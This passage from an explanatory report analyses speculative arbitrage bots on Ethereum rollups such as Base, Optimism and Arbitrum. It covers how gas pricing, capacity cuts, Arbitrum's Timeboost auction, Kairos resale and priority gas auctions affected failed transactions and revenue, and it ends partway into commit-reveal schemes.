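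| Network | Gas price (gwei) | Cost of one attempt | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 12 | $9.00 | cannot pay |
| Arbitrum (minimum price) | 0.01 | 0.75 cents | 1 in 133 |
| Base | 0.0047 | 0.35 cents | 1 in 284 |
| Optimism | 0.0003 | 0.02 cents | 1 in 4,444 |

The attempt would lose money on Ethereum even if it were certain to succeed, but on Optimism a bot could fail more than four thousand times for each dollar it won and still break even.

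In March 2024, an Ethereum upgrade called Dencun gave rollups a cheaper way to store their data on the main network. *First-Spammed, First-Served* (Gogol, Schneider and Tessone, 2025) reports that a rollup transaction often cost $0.50 to $1 before the upgrade and less than one cent on average afterwards. A bot competing for a $1 prize at 50 cents per attempt has to win half the time to break even, but at one cent per attempt it only has to win once in a hundred tries.

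### How much of the network did speculation use?

*Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* measured how often transactions from arbitrage contracts ended in a trade, counting only transactions that at least checked an exchange. The share was 95.8 per cent on Ethereum, 52.6 per cent on Arbitrum, 12 per cent on Optimism and 6.3 per cent on Base.

In the first quarter of 2025, arbitrage contracts used 51 per cent of all gas on Base and 55 per cent on Optimism, but paid only 23 and 17 per cent of the fees. On Arbitrum they used about 7 per cent of gas. The fees are low partly because a speculative bot doesn't need to be at the front of the block. A place near the end is cheap, and by then more users' trades will have moved prices.

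Arbitrum's higher minimum price fits the break-even rule, but Arbitrum also had shorter blocks and ran transactions in order of arrival. It kept its capacity unchanged after Dencun, while Base increased its capacity roughly tenfold. We cannot tell from this comparison which of these differences kept speculation down on Arbitrum.

When a speculative transaction finds no profitable trade, it usually stops without reverting, and the network records it as successful. Among the ten largest arbitrage bots on Base, only about one transaction in 20,000 reverted, although fewer than one in a hundred made a trade. Counting only reverts therefore misses nearly all the failed attempts on Base. On Arbitrum, failed attempts usually did revert.

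Gogol and colleagues studied a different group of failures, transactions that reverted. On the rollups they examined, the share of transactions that reverted rose from around 5 per cent before Dencun to between 10 and 20 per cent afterwards. On Arbitrum, Optimism and Unichain, more than 80 per cent of the reverted transactions were attempts to swap tokens.

They conclude that bots prefer sending duplicates to bidding for position. On very fast networks, a transaction with a low fee can run before one with a higher fee arrives, so a high bid doesn't guarantee an earlier position. More than half of the reverted transactions on Arbitrum and Optimism offered no priority fee. But most of those on Base and ZKsync did, and on every network in the study priority fees made up over half of the fees paid on reverted transactions, so many bots were evidently bidding as well as sending duplicates.

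Gogol and colleagues also give a reason to split one trade into several smaller ones. Their model assumes that large trades fail more often because they move the price further and use more gas. Suppose one large trade would earn $100 but succeeds half the time, while each of ten small trades would earn $10 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The large trade earns $50 on average and the small ones earn $80 together, so splitting pays unless the nine extra fees exceed $30. At less than a cent each, those fees total less than nine cents. The study did not establish whether bots split their trades as the model implies they should, and it found that some sent exact copies.

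### Does extra capacity go to the bots?

Flashbots argued in 2025 that MEV had become the main limit on how far blockchains could grow. Its evidence came mostly from Base, which was processing 15 million units of gas a second in November 2024, including 12 million for non-speculative transactions. Over the next four months, the total grew by 11 million, and speculative bots used almost all of the increase.

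Flashbots illustrated the waste with a bot that made about 350 failed attempts for each success. The failures and the success together used about 132 million units of gas, whereas a simple arbitrage between two pools needs about 200,000. The successful trade in the example earned 12 cents. At the median gas price arbitrage bots paid on Base in early 2025, and with ETH at $2,500, 132 million units would have cost around $1.55. Either this bot paid much less than the median, or it relied on larger trades than this one.

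Flashbots has a commercial interest in its conclusion because it develops the kind of auction it proposes as a remedy, in which searchers bid openly for the right to trade directly after a user. Its figures for gas use are nevertheless close to those in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, by researchers at ETH Zurich. Its larger claim rests on four months of heavy trading in novelty tokens. Flashbots itself reports that capacity for other users began to grow again when that trading died down after February 2025. Wang and colleagues estimate that speculation absorbed about half of the capacity Base added over the longer period from Dencun to early 2025.

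In the free-entry model by Wang and colleagues, bots keep joining until none can expect a profit. Suppose a block contains price gaps worth *r* in total, along with *S* speculative transactions in random order. Each transaction uses *s* units of gas at price *g*.

Consider a single gap and three attempts. The gap can open before the first attempt, between the first and second, between the second and third, or after the third. All four positions are equally likely, and only in the last does nobody capture the profit. With *S* attempts there are *S* + 1 positions, so bots capture the gap with probability *S*/(*S* + 1), and each attempt earns *r*/(*S* + 1) on average. Bots stop entering when this equals the cost of an attempt:

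*r*/(*S* + 1) = *s* × *g*, so *S* = *r*/(*s* × *g*) − 1.

If the gaps in a block are worth $1 and an attempt costs one cent, bots send 99 attempts. They spend 99 cents and capture 99 cents on average. If the gas price doubles, they send 49 attempts and spend 98 cents. Doubling the price therefore roughly halves the computation but hardly changes what bots pay, so more of their spending is a transfer to the sequencer.

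This solution applies when blocks have room to spare and gas costs the minimum the network allows. When blocks are full, bots also push up the price for other users. As the network adds capacity, the price falls and speculative attempts fill a growing share of each addition. Once there is room for every user and every attempt worth making at the minimum price, further capacity stays empty.

This changes as the number of users grows, because their trades create the price gaps. For example, ordinary users might create gaps worth 5 cents for every 10 million units of gas they use, while an attempt uses a million units and costs a cent.

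| Gas from ordinary users | Value of gaps | Attempts | Speculative share of gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $0.05 | 4 | 29% |
| 100 million | $0.50 | 49 | 33% |
| 1 billion | $5.00 | 499 | 33% |

The amount of waste keeps growing, but its share of the network levels off at a third. At twice the gas price, it would level off at a fifth. This is consistent with what Flashbots saw on Base, where capacity grew much faster than ordinary use.

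The prediction assumes that the value of price gaps grows no faster than ordinary trading. Wang and colleagues found that this value grew roughly in proportion to ordinary trading on Base, but more than proportionally on Arbitrum. If the Arbitrum pattern continued as a network grew, the number of attempts per unit of ordinary gas would keep rising, and so would the speculative share.

The model's assumption that bots make no profit is also doubtful. Flashbots grouped contracts by the address that collected their profits and found that two operators were behind more than 80 per cent of speculation on Base. Operators with so little competition may hold back attempts that would mainly compete with their own bots. Bots would then speculate less than the model predicts, and the operators would keep part of the prize.

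### Three kinds of bot

Failed attempts look much alike on the ledger, whether a bot was searching blindly or had lost a race. To tell the two apart, Wu and Öz looked at successful trades. They collected all 21.4 million atomic arbitrages they could detect on Base from June 2025 to February 2026, along with 986 million failed attempts by the same 4,365 bots.

The study sampled up to 50 successes per bot per week and examined every step of the computation. Some bots traded immediately, so they must have chosen the route beforehand. Others first checked prices, but only in the pools where they went on to trade. The rest were still looking for a route, because they also read prices in pools they did not use. They typically made 40 price checks before the first trade.

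| | Route chosen in advance | Route checked before trading | Search during execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful arbitrages | 7.67 million | 8.83 million | 4.87 million |
| Failed attempts | 23.63 million | 27.63 million | 934.30 million |
| Failures per success | 3.1 | 3.1 | 192 |
| Success rate, average over bots | 42.51% | 18.49% | 4.58% |
| Success rate, all attempts pooled | 24.5% | 24.2% | 0.5% |
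| Typical gas per failed attempt | 352,000 | 64,800 | 277,000 |
| Cost per success, failures included | 0.000095 ETH | 0.000045 ETH | 0.000253 ETH |

The pooled success rate matters for the load on the network because it counts every attempt equally. The average over bots gives each bot the same weight, however many attempts it makes. Suppose one bot succeeds once in ten attempts and another succeeds 1,000 times in a million. Their average success rate is about 5 per cent, but only about one attempt in a thousand succeeds. For bots that search during execution, the average of 4.58 per cent corresponds to about 21 failures per success, but the pooled figure is 192.

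These bots made 23 per cent of the successful trades and 95 per cent of the failed attempts. Their failed attempts used almost 20 per cent of all gas on Base, while all bots' successful arbitrages combined used 1.31 per cent.

Even so, failures cost the senders little. At $2,500 per ETH, a success and the 192 failures that came with it together cost about 63 cents. In the November 2018 auction on Ethereum, Bot B paid almost 18 times as much in ETH for one failed transaction.

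A bot that checks a chosen route may be confirming a trade it found earlier or searching among very few pools, and the evidence doesn't show which. Wu and Öz also had to assume that a bot's failures in a given week came from the same design as its successes. If a single sampled success showed a broad search, they assigned all of the bot's failures that week to the third column, which could overstate that column's share. They also left out bots that never succeeded, so the total number of failures is probably too low.

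Searching during execution costs the most per success, but it can still pay when nobody knows yet where the profits will be. When two new tokens, MIRROR and AVNT, launched on Base on 8 and 9 September 2025, the number of bots searching this way jumped from a few dozen to 220 in one week. Over four weeks, they made 147 million failed attempts. Of the 504 bots active in that period, 464 appeared only then.

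Arbitrage in AVNT continued after September, but bots that chose their routes in advance took the largest share of it. Wu and Öz suggest that a new token brings many untested pools and short-lived price gaps, which a broad search can exploit before anyone has mapped the pools. Once the routes are familiar, calculating before trading is cheaper.

### Cutting capacity on Base

Base changed three rules in nine months. On 18 June 2025 it lowered its gas target, the amount of computation it aims to fit into a block, from 70 million units to 50 million. On 7 July it began ordering transactions every 200 milliseconds instead of every two seconds. In December it set a minimum gas price, which it then raised in steps. The first two changes came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

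Wang and colleagues compared the 30 days before the cut in capacity with the 30 days after it. Gas used by speculative contracts fell by 34 per cent, and all other gas use fell by 24 per cent. Speculative contracts' share of all gas used fell from 37 to 34 per cent.

Removing speculation this way also removed a lot of ordinary use. Ordinary users were using more gas to begin with, so they account for about 55 per cent of the gas that disappeared. Some of the transactions they stopped making may have been of little value, but the measurements don't show which transactions Base lost.

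The cut may not have caused the whole decline either. Faster ordering began within the 30 days after it, and a boom in tokens linked to AI agents was ending at about the same time. In a longer comparison covering 912 days, Wang and colleagues found that a 1 per cent higher gas target was associated with 1.64 per cent more speculative gas. This supports a link between capacity and speculation, although Base also tended to add capacity when trading was growing.

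### Ordering transactions ten times as often

Under the new ordering, Base fills each two-second block in ten slices. The early slices have less room, so a transaction that searches many pools may not fit, and one that searches fewer can take the trade first. Wu and Öz expected this to drive out the bots with the broadest searches.

The number of bots searching during execution fell from 782 in the four weeks before the change to 157 in the four weeks after it. The bots that disappeared had typically made 57 price checks before a successful trade. Among the 37 that stayed and kept the same design, the typical number of checks fell from 39 to 12, and the gas used by a failed attempt fell by more than half.

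But the remaining bots sent many more transactions. Failed attempts by this group rose from 68.4 million to 70.5 million, and failures per bot in an average week rose from about 72,000 to 315,000. The change had made broad searches less useful without charging anything for frequent ones. The average success rate of bots that chose their routes in advance rose from 35.8 to 43.6 per cent.

The effect on space was larger but slower. Before the change, failed searches used between a third and nearly half of Base's gas each week. Their share later fell to around 15 per cent, mostly after the four-week comparison had ended, when a few very active bots left or scaled back. Shorter rounds probably contributed to the decline, but they didn't cause all of it, because the number of these bots had already dropped from 309 in mid-June to 179 in the week before the change.

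Shorter rounds also reduced what bots bid for position. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* compares June 2025 with August 2025 for two groups of very active addresses. The first group was 3,032 searchers that bid high and often failed, and the second was 8,053 addresses that rarely competed. The searchers' average priority fee fell by 0.187 gwei per unit of gas relative to the other group's, a drop equal to 59 per cent of the searchers' June average.

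Bots once had to outbid every rival in a two-second block, but now they compete only with those whose transactions arrive for the same slice of it. Rivals were already scarce in June, when 81 per cent of the opportunities that these searchers pursued had only one of them competing. When a bot had no competition, the winning fee was nearly the same before and after the change. Fees fell mainly because bots paid less extra to outbid each other.

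The estimate of 59 per cent may be too high, because the study picked searchers partly for their unusually high bids, and such bids tend to fall back anyway. When the researchers selected addresses using only June data, so that August bids couldn't affect the selection, bids fell by 0.120 gwei instead of 0.187. But addresses chosen for high bids in June would probably still bid less in August anyway.

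Wu and Öz found that successful searching bots paid more in priority fees after the change. This rise and the 59 per cent fall seem to conflict because they cover different groups. Many of the lowest bidders among the searching bots had left, which raised the average for those that remained, whereas the 59 per cent fall is for addresses active both before and after the change.

Priority fees on Base are a transfer to the sequencer, so lower fees do not in themselves reduce waste. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* could not establish whether shorter rounds changed the share of attempts that reverted.

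### Setting a minimum price

Before December 2025, the base fee on Base could fall almost to zero when blocks had room to spare. The network then introduced a minimum of 0.0002 gwei and raised it four times by late February. Wang and colleagues compared the period after each step with an equally long period before it.

| New minimum (gwei) | Change in speculative gas | Change in other gas |
|---|---|---|
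| 0.0002 | −40% | +9% |
| 0.0005 | −55% | +19% |
| 0.001 | +104% | −6% |
| 0.002 | +48% | −6% |
| 0.005 | −20% | −3% |

Speculative gas fell after three of the steps and rose after two. The two increases coincided with a burst of arbitrage opportunities in late January and early February. Under the break-even rule, a larger prize can outweigh a higher cost. Over the whole period, the speculative share of gas fell from 27 per cent to about 10 per cent, and it was mostly below 10 per cent from March to June 2026.

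Wu and Öz found that bots making many attempts for small trades were the most likely to leave, while some equally persistent bots survived because their trades were large. Among the searching bots that remained, trading volume per attempt rose from $0.36 to $0.87 around the first step and from $0.46 to $1.31 around the last. Unlike the survivors of the July change, these bots did not search fewer pools per attempt. The minimum price had removed searches that earned too little, whatever their size.

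The minimum probably does not explain the whole decline. At 0.005 gwei, it is only slightly above the median price that arbitrage bots were paying on Base in early 2025, when they used half of the network. Speculation on that scale must have been worthwhile then because arbitrage opportunities were larger or easier to find. If trading booms again, the same minimum may deter much less speculation.

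Arbitrum doubled its minimum gas price in January 2026, which provides another test of the zero-profit model. In that model, doubling the price should cut speculation by about half if the prizes stay the same. Speculative gas use was 23 per cent lower in the following 90 days than in the 90 days before, and other gas use was 16 per cent lower. Speculation fell less than predicted partly because three short-lived contracts together used 45 per cent of Arbitrum's speculative gas in February.

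In a discussion of Wu and Öz's results on a Flashbots forum, one reader argued that Base should raise its minimum fee tenfold. A typical payment in a dollar-backed token would then cost about 0.4 cents, still below Base's target of one cent. Someone on the researchers' side agreed that this would make searching during execution unprofitable and remove about 95 per cent of the failures in their data. The other failures came from bots that had found a trade or chosen a route beforehand. Some bots that now search during execution might switch to finding trades beforehand, and when several find the same trade, all but one will still fail.

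Unichain, another rollup, tried to remove these failures by dropping transactions that would revert. Gogol and colleagues found almost no reverts there while the protection was active. But a bot can avoid the filter by checking the price and ending the transaction without a revert, so its failed attempt still takes up space in the block.

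## What happened when Arbitrum changed its ordering rule twice?

Arbitrum twice changed how it orders transactions, whereas Base kept sorting them by fee while it changed its capacity, round length and minimum price. Until April 2025, Arbitrum's sequencer ran transactions in order of arrival. It then sold priority one minute at a time in an auction called Timeboost. Since 23 September 2026, bots have bid for position with each transaction, as they did on Ethereum in 2018, but without seeing each other's bids.

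### Racing for a connection

When Arbitrum ordered transactions by arrival time, searchers could not pay for an earlier place, so they spent money on speed. One searcher complained in the discussion of *The power of faster blocks*, a post on Arbitrum's research forum, that competing meant placing servers as close to the sequencer as possible.

Searchers also raced to receive the sequencer's output. A server called a relay sent each update to its subscribers one after another, in random order, so a searcher with many subscriptions was more likely to get one copy early. If there are 100,000 connections, a searcher with one is about 50,000th in line on average, while a searcher with 1,000 gets its earliest copy about 100th. If everyone opens more connections, nobody gains and the relay has more work. By February 2023 the relay was serving 100,000 to 150,000 connections at a time, according to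 *Thoughts on Arbitrum's Proposal to Score Connections by PoW*.

Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, was working on a remedy in which the relay would serve the 25 subscribers with the best solutions to a computational puzzle first and everyone else 50 milliseconds later. The forum post objected that searchers, who were making perhaps $5 million to $20 million a year on Arbitrum, would spend much of that money on graphics processors and electricity. It suggested selling the places instead, for example in a weekly sealed auction in which the top five bidders each pay the sixth-highest bid. Arbitrum's research team replied, accepting the argument against the puzzle and pointing to a plan for selling priority.

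### Selling time instead of speed

In that plan, *Time boost*, a sender could pay to have a transaction treated as if it had arrived earlier. A fee *F* would buy a head start of *gF*/(*F* + *c*), where *g* is the upper limit of half a second and *c* is a constant that sets the price. If *c* were one cent, a fee of one cent would buy 0.25 seconds and a fee of nine cents would buy 0.45 seconds. No fee could buy the full half second, so the sequencer would never have to hold a transaction longer than that before deciding its place in the order.

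*Buying Time* (Mamageishvili, Kelkar and colleagues, 2023) analyses how such a rule would change spending. In one of its models, two traders each learn privately what a trade is worth to them, with every value between $0 and $1 equally likely, and then decide how much to spend. Each spends about 17 cents on average, whether they can buy only speed or can also pay fees. The rule changes only who receives the money. With a large enough maximum head start, over 90 per cent of the spending goes to the network as fees.

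This result assumes that traders can buy speed after they learn what a trade is worth, but firms usually rent servers in advance. A firm that already has the fastest connection can win with a smaller fee. Forum readers raised this objection, and Offchain Labs agreed that its plan would reduce the incentive to invest in speed but not remove it.

The Timeboost that Arbitrum launched on 17 April 2025 dropped the formula and worked as follows:

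1. Bidding for each minute opened 60 seconds before it began and closed after 45 seconds. The remaining 15 seconds were for recording the result on the ledger.
2. Bids were sealed. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, or a reserve price of 0.001 ETH if there was no other bid above it.
3. During the minute, the sequencer ran the winner's transactions in order of arrival and treated everyone else's as if they had arrived 200 milliseconds later.
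4. If nobody bought the minute, there was no delay, and plain arrival order applied.

Capponi and Zhu modelled why this should reduce duplicates. When message delays are random, a trader's chance of being first equals its share of all the copies sent. If three traders compete for a $10 trade and a failed copy costs one cent, they send about 667 copies in total at equilibrium. The auction winner's head start makes most of these copies pointless. Suppose a message takes 50 milliseconds on average, and the winner and one rival each send a single copy. The head start cuts the rival's chance of being first from 50% to less than 1%.

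### Fewer duplicates, but many failures

To test the prediction, Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with Avalanche, Base, Optimism and Polygon for two months on either side of the launch. They counted a transaction as repeated if the same sender had submitted an identical one within two seconds. Repeated transactions on Arbitrum fell by about 0.7 standard deviations relative to the other networks. Their separate analysis of Arbitrum alone, which controlled for trading volume and gas prices, implies a fall of 36 to 44 per cent.

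A longer study, *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025), gives a less favourable picture. It examined 1.3 billion Arbitrum transactions from January 2025 to April 2026. The share that reverted fell from 13.83 per cent before the launch to 12.61 per cent after it. But the transaction counts imply that daily traffic grew by more than a quarter, so the number of reverts rose from roughly 320,000 to 375,000 a day.

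Transactions with priority reverted 30.49 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for the others. A head start does not guarantee a profitable trade, because a transaction the trader has not yet seen may already have moved the price. Messias and Ferreira Torres conclude that Timeboost moved spam into the priority lane instead of eliminating it.

Both studies can be right. Identical copies may have become rarer while bots kept sending other attempts that failed. Capponi and Zhu also covered only the first two months. Reverts are a rough measure of racing, since ordinary users' trades can revert too. Neither study measured what firms spent on servers and connections.

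### Why a few firms bought nearly every minute

Messias and Ferreira Torres counted 494,608 auctions up to 13 April 2026. Three bidders won 99.74 per cent of them: the trading firms Selini Capital and Wintermute, and a reseller called Kairos. The typical auction attracted two bids.

A minute of priority is worth most to a firm with enough capital to trade on every price gap that appears in it. Suppose those gaps are worth $20 to a large firm, but a smaller firm has only enough capital to earn $5 from them. The large firm can outbid the small one every time, and it pays only about $5 because the second-highest bid sets the price. If the network sold priority one trade at a time, the small firm could compete for the trades it can afford.

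Offchain Labs' *Transition Arbitrum One ordering policy to Priority Gas Auctions* (2026) proposed replacing Timeboost. In the forum discussion of the proposal, one searcher complained that Wintermute could put so much capital to work in a minute that the searcher could never expect to earn as much, and so had no reason to bid.

Firms used priority mainly for arbitrage between Arbitrum's exchanges and centralised ones, which requires money on both sides. Atomic arbitrage needs much less capital, but its profits would not have covered the price of the priority minutes. After the launch, 89 per cent of the atomic arbitrages that Messias and Ferreira Torres detected went through the ordinary lane.

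Bidders also had to commit before they knew what the minute would be worth. A trade at the end of the minute came 75 seconds after bidding closed. Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *TimeBoost*, estimated what winners earned in August 2025 by assuming that they resold each purchase at Binance's price five seconds later. For individual minutes, the correlation between the winning bid and the estimated profit was only 0.32 for Wintermute and 0.26 for Selini, but it exceeded 0.8 when the researchers added up bids and profits over half-hour periods. Bidders could tell when a busy period had begun, but could not reliably predict which minutes would be lucrative.

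This uncertainty should lower bids, because cautious bidders pay less for an unpredictable prize. Ko and Park (2025) found in *Impact of Volatility on Time-Based Transaction Ordering Policies* that the bids fit this explanation. The uncertainty also gives large firms an advantage. Wintermute won over 21,000 minutes in August, enough for profitable and unprofitable ones to average out, whereas a small firm might run out of money before that happened.

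Wintermute paid about $342,000 for its minutes that month, and Selini paid $237,000. Mamageishvili and colleagues estimated the firms' trading profits before these payments at $578,000 and $496,000 respectively. Excluding trades that seemed to lose money, which may not have been arbitrage, raises the estimates to $1.28 million and $865,000. The payments therefore came to between 27 and 59 per cent of estimated profits, depending on the firm and the method.

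The winners left much of what they bought unused. On average, they had a transaction in only 11 per cent of the blocks in their minute. The 200-millisecond delay still applied to everyone else's transactions for the whole minute.

### How resale weakened the auction

Kairos, a service from Gattaca, bought minutes of priority access in the main auction and resold it one transaction at a time, in its own auctions about every 100 milliseconds. Its customers could wait to pay for priority until they saw a price gap. In early 2026 Kairos added separate lanes for arbitrage with centralised exchanges. On 12 February Wintermute and Selini stopped competing in the main auction and switched to Kairos. Öz, Schlegel and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*, counted who won before and after.

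| Period in 2026 | Minutes sold | Wintermute | Selini | Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 February | 17,065 | 45.0% | 53.4% | 1.4% |
| 12–18 February | 8,593 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| 18–25 February | 194 | 72.7% | 3.6% | 23.7% |
| 25 February–12 March | 21,837 | 11.3% | 9.8% | 78.4% |

On 18 February, Arbitrum raised the reserve price from 0.001 to 0.0075 ETH. Bidders bought only 194 of the roughly 10,000 minutes in the following week, and Arbitrum then restored the old price.

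Wintermute and Selini later returned to bidding in most auctions, but with much lower bids. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so this cuts revenue even if the winner bids as much as before. If Kairos bids 0.010 ETH and the next bid drops from 0.0063 ETH to 0.0015 ETH, Arbitrum's revenue drops by the same amount. These figures match the averages in *When Ahead-of-Time Allocation Fails*, a summary of the study by Öz and his co-authors. On average, Arbitrum received 63 per cent of the top bid before the switch and about 15 per cent after it.

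Resale sells access in small pieces, which can give each trade to whoever values it most, and it lets traders pay later, when they know more about what they are buying. Either benefit should have increased the total profit from trading. But Öz and his co-authors found that the firms' surplus stayed at about the same level while Arbitrum's share fell, so they conclude that weaker competition explains most of the change.

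The ledger does not show whether the firms still compete within Kairos, because they pay for its special lanes privately. Kairos's profits are also unknown. By April 2026 it had spent 301 ETH on minutes, and the ledger recorded only 12 ETH in payments to it.

Reselling also let several racers use the same lane. About 41 per cent of the transactions that went through Kairos reverted. In one block, Messias and Ferreira Torres found that two Kairos transactions succeeded and four reverted. All six succeeded when they re-ran each one alone at the top of the block, so Kairos seems to have checked them separately without detecting that they conflicted. The four that reverted had also paid Kairos nothing for priority.

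Offchain Labs tried again to support the price. On 27 April 2026, it introduced a reserve price that changed every minute with market conditions, according to its *Announcement of Dynamic Reserve Price Change* (2026).

### The case for Timeboost

Revenue is the best argument for Timeboost. By mid-2026 it had brought in about $7.46 million, according to Entropy Advisors, a consultancy that took part in the forum discussion. The money went to the Arbitrum DAO, the organisation of token holders that governs the network. Under arrival order, the DAO earned only transaction fees from the races.

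This was still small compared with what searchers were taking. Blockworks' *Arbitrum’s Timeboost goes live, generates $2,491 in DAO revenue on day 1* reported an estimate that searchers extracted $29.3 million on Arbitrum in March 2025. After the shift to Kairos, Entropy estimated Timeboost's revenue at only about $2 million a year.

Offchain Labs also said Timeboost made the network fairer to users. Anyone could bid, and the winner could not see other people's pending transactions, so it could not sandwich their trades. But users already had that protection under arrival order, which had no public mempool either. Timeboost moved the advantage from the best-connected firms to those that could afford to buy priority for a whole minute, and two firms held it most of the time. The claim about spam is better supported, at least for identical copies of transactions in the early months.

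Entropy argued for a change partly on the finding that Timeboost captured only 1.74 per cent of the revenue from atomic arbitrage, while priority fees on Base captured 7.34 per cent. The comparison is unfair to Timeboost because it leaves out arbitrage with centralised exchanges, which was the main reason firms bought the minutes.

### Bidding returns, with hidden bids

Offchain Labs gave two main reasons for replacing Timeboost. Few searchers had been willing to build the tools needed to estimate in advance what a minute of priority would be worth. Also, on a newer type of exchange, a market maker continually updates its own prices and needs cheap priority many times a minute, which it can't get if a competitor holds the express lane. Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61* (2026) records that priority gas auctions began on 23 September 2026, after votes by token holders.

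Despite the shared name, the rules differ in important ways from those of Ethereum's early bidding wars.

| | Ethereum, 2018 | Arbitrum, since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see a pending bid | anyone who runs a node | only the sequencer |
| When bidding ends | at a random time, after 15 seconds on average | every 125 milliseconds |
| What a rival can do about a bid | see it and top it | guess it in advance |
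| What the winner pays | its own bid | its own bid, plus a base fee |
| What a loser pays if its transaction reverts | its bid, on the gas used | its bid, on the gas used, plus a base fee |
| Who receives the bids | the miner | the DAO (97%) and a fund for developers (3%) |
| Transactions with low bids | may wait indefinitely | move up the queue each round |

Because bids are hidden, bots can no longer respond to each other's raises, deter rivals with a high opening bid, or punish a rival that breaks a truce. Each bot is in the same position as in the all-pay contest for 1 ETH, except that a loser pays only part of its bid.

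Speed still matters at the end of each round. Offchain Labs criticised fixed rounds for this reason in 2023, when it was defending its original plan. If one trader's messages arrive *d* milliseconds sooner than another's and a round lasts *g* milliseconds, the slower trader misses the round for a share *d*/*g* of opportunities, so the faster one has no competition and can win with a bid of almost nothing. A lead of 25 milliseconds matters in 0.2 per cent of cases when rounds last twelve seconds, but in 20 per cent when they last 125 milliseconds.

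A theoretical paper, *Transaction Ordering Auctions* (2023), goes further and concludes that bidders in such rounds will spend all their expected profits on speed. Random message delays on rollups should weaken this effect, but the sequencer breaks ties between equal bids by arrival time, which gives traders another reason to be fast.

The sequencer's operator may vary the number of rounds per block from one to ten during the first two years, so a round can last from 250 milliseconds down to 25. At 25 milliseconds, the trader in the example would never compete against its slower rival. According to the proposal, the rule turns back into arrival order if rounds become too short. Bids on Base fell after it shortened its rounds, so short rounds may also reduce revenue.

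Arbitrum gives low bidders some protection by raising the priority of every waiting transaction after each round, as if its sender had bid more. The increase is *p*/(2*K*), where *p* is the bid of the last transaction to get in and *K* is the number of rounds per block, currently two. If *p* is 0.04 gwei in every round, a transaction that bids nothing gains 0.01 gwei per round. After four rounds, or half a second, it matches the 0.04 gwei bid and wins the tie because it arrived earlier. Arbitrum's *Introduction to PGA (Priority Gas Auctions)* explains that the sender pays nothing for this increase.

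Users who don't bid are still worse off at busy times than those who do. Arbitrum acknowledges this drawback in its guidance for other networks, and also notes that the auction brings in little money when there is no congestion.

Some forum members feared that public bidding would bring sandwich trades to Arbitrum. Offchain Labs replied that the mempool would stay private and that the transaction order would become public only after it was final. Users must still trust the sequencer, which sees every pending transaction, not to misuse that information.

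### What Arbitrum's record cannot settle

The new auction had been running for just over ten weeks by early December 2026, and no study yet seems to have examined its effect on fees, failed transactions or the number of firms that win. The DAO plans to vote every six months on distributing the proceeds, so the first full account of revenue may not come until spring.

Even with more data, a simple comparison of the months before and after the switch would not isolate the effect of bidding. On the same day, Arbitrum stopped selling minutes of faster access and ended the 200-millisecond delay for everyone else. The package token holders voted on also included a faster feed of the sequencer's output, which could affect who wins races under any bidding rule. A drop in failed transactions might come from any of these changes, or from a quiet market with fewer price gaps.

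The Timeboost comparison has similar problems. Arbitrum doubled its minimum gas price in January 2026, which made failed attempts more expensive, and a month later the move to Kairos changed how firms used priority. An average over the whole year combines these effects with the auction's.

Capponi and Zhu's comparison with other networks is stronger, because it removes the effects of changes that all of them shared, such as swings in the price of ETH. But only Arbitrum changed its rule, so something else that happened only on Arbitrum could have produced the same result. The comparison also depends on the other networks' rules staying the same. The study's data end on 17 June 2025, the day before Base cut its capacity, so a longer comparison would have had to account for Base's changes.

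Offchain Labs could run a better test by turning priority fees on and off on randomly chosen days. The 2026 proposal gave it a switch for doing this without another vote, though the switch was intended for emergencies. Researchers could then compare the two rules under similar market conditions and see how bots change their bids and attempts from day to day. The test would not show whether firms would eventually buy fewer servers, because they would keep their equipment for the days when speed decided the order.

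## Can hidden orders or batch trading remove the reason to race?

Arbitrum's hidden bids stop bots from reacting to each other's bids, but each bot still has a reason to be first. Other designs try to make being first less valuable, either by hiding what a transaction does until its position is final or by giving every trade in a batch the same price.

### Two meanings of commitment

A cryptographic commitment binds its maker to a message that nobody else can read yet, like a note in a sealed envelope. But a commitment in Chicken is useless unless the rival knows about it. If Ann secretly locks her steering, she is as bound as if she had thrown out the wheel, but Ben has no reason to swerve.

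Hiding a transaction's contents stops generalised frontrunners from copying it. It also hides the bid, so traders can't scare off rivals with a high opening bid, as Capponi and colleagues believe some did on Uniswap.

In Chicken, secrecy removes the reason to commit early, but drivers still have a reason to commit. By the earlier calculation, two drivers who can't see each other's steering wheels would each still lock their own one time in ten.

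Ann could also open her envelope early. *Mempool Privacy* (2023) notes that people who encrypt their transactions can still disclose the contents or make misleading claims about them. If Ann can prove to Ben what she has committed to before he decides, she can deter him again, which restores the advantage of being early.

### Commit first, reveal later

The simplest way to hide an order is with a hash function, which turns any message into a short string of characters. The same message always gives the same string, but in practice nobody can recover the message from the string or find another message that gives the same string. Suppose Nora wants to spend 10 ETH in the exchange pool from the earlier sandwich example.

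1. She attaches a long random number to her order and publishes only the hash of the two together. Without the random number, a bot could hash "spend 1 ETH", "spend 2 ETH" and so on until it found a match.
2. The network gives the hash a place in line.
3. Nora publishes the order and the random number, and anyone can check that they match the hash.
4. The network runs her order in the place it assigned at step 2.

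A bot that reads the order at step 3 is too late to get in front of it, so Nora gets 120 tokens. She would have received 100 if the bot had sandwiched her order.

The weak point is step 3, because the sender can decide not to reveal. Suppose a trader commits to buying 1 ETH for $3,600, and by the time of the reveal it is equally likely to be worth $3,610 or $3,590. Always revealing earns the trader nothing on average, but revealing only when the price has risen earns $10 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $5.

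A deposit that the trader forfeits by staying silent reduces this gain. With a $4 deposit, the trader makes $10 or loses $4, so withholding still earns $3 on average. Only a deposit of at least $10 removes the incentive to withhold. In general, the deposit must cover the largest loss the trader could avoid, which is hard to know in advance.

*EIP-8184* (Elowsson, Florentine and Ma, 2026) proposes LUCID, a scheme of this kind for Ethereum. The sender publishes an encrypted transaction, and a builder commits to the transaction's position. The sender, or someone the sender chooses, then releases a short key. A committee of validators votes on which keys arrived in time, and the decrypted transactions run at the start of the next block, normally twelve seconds later.

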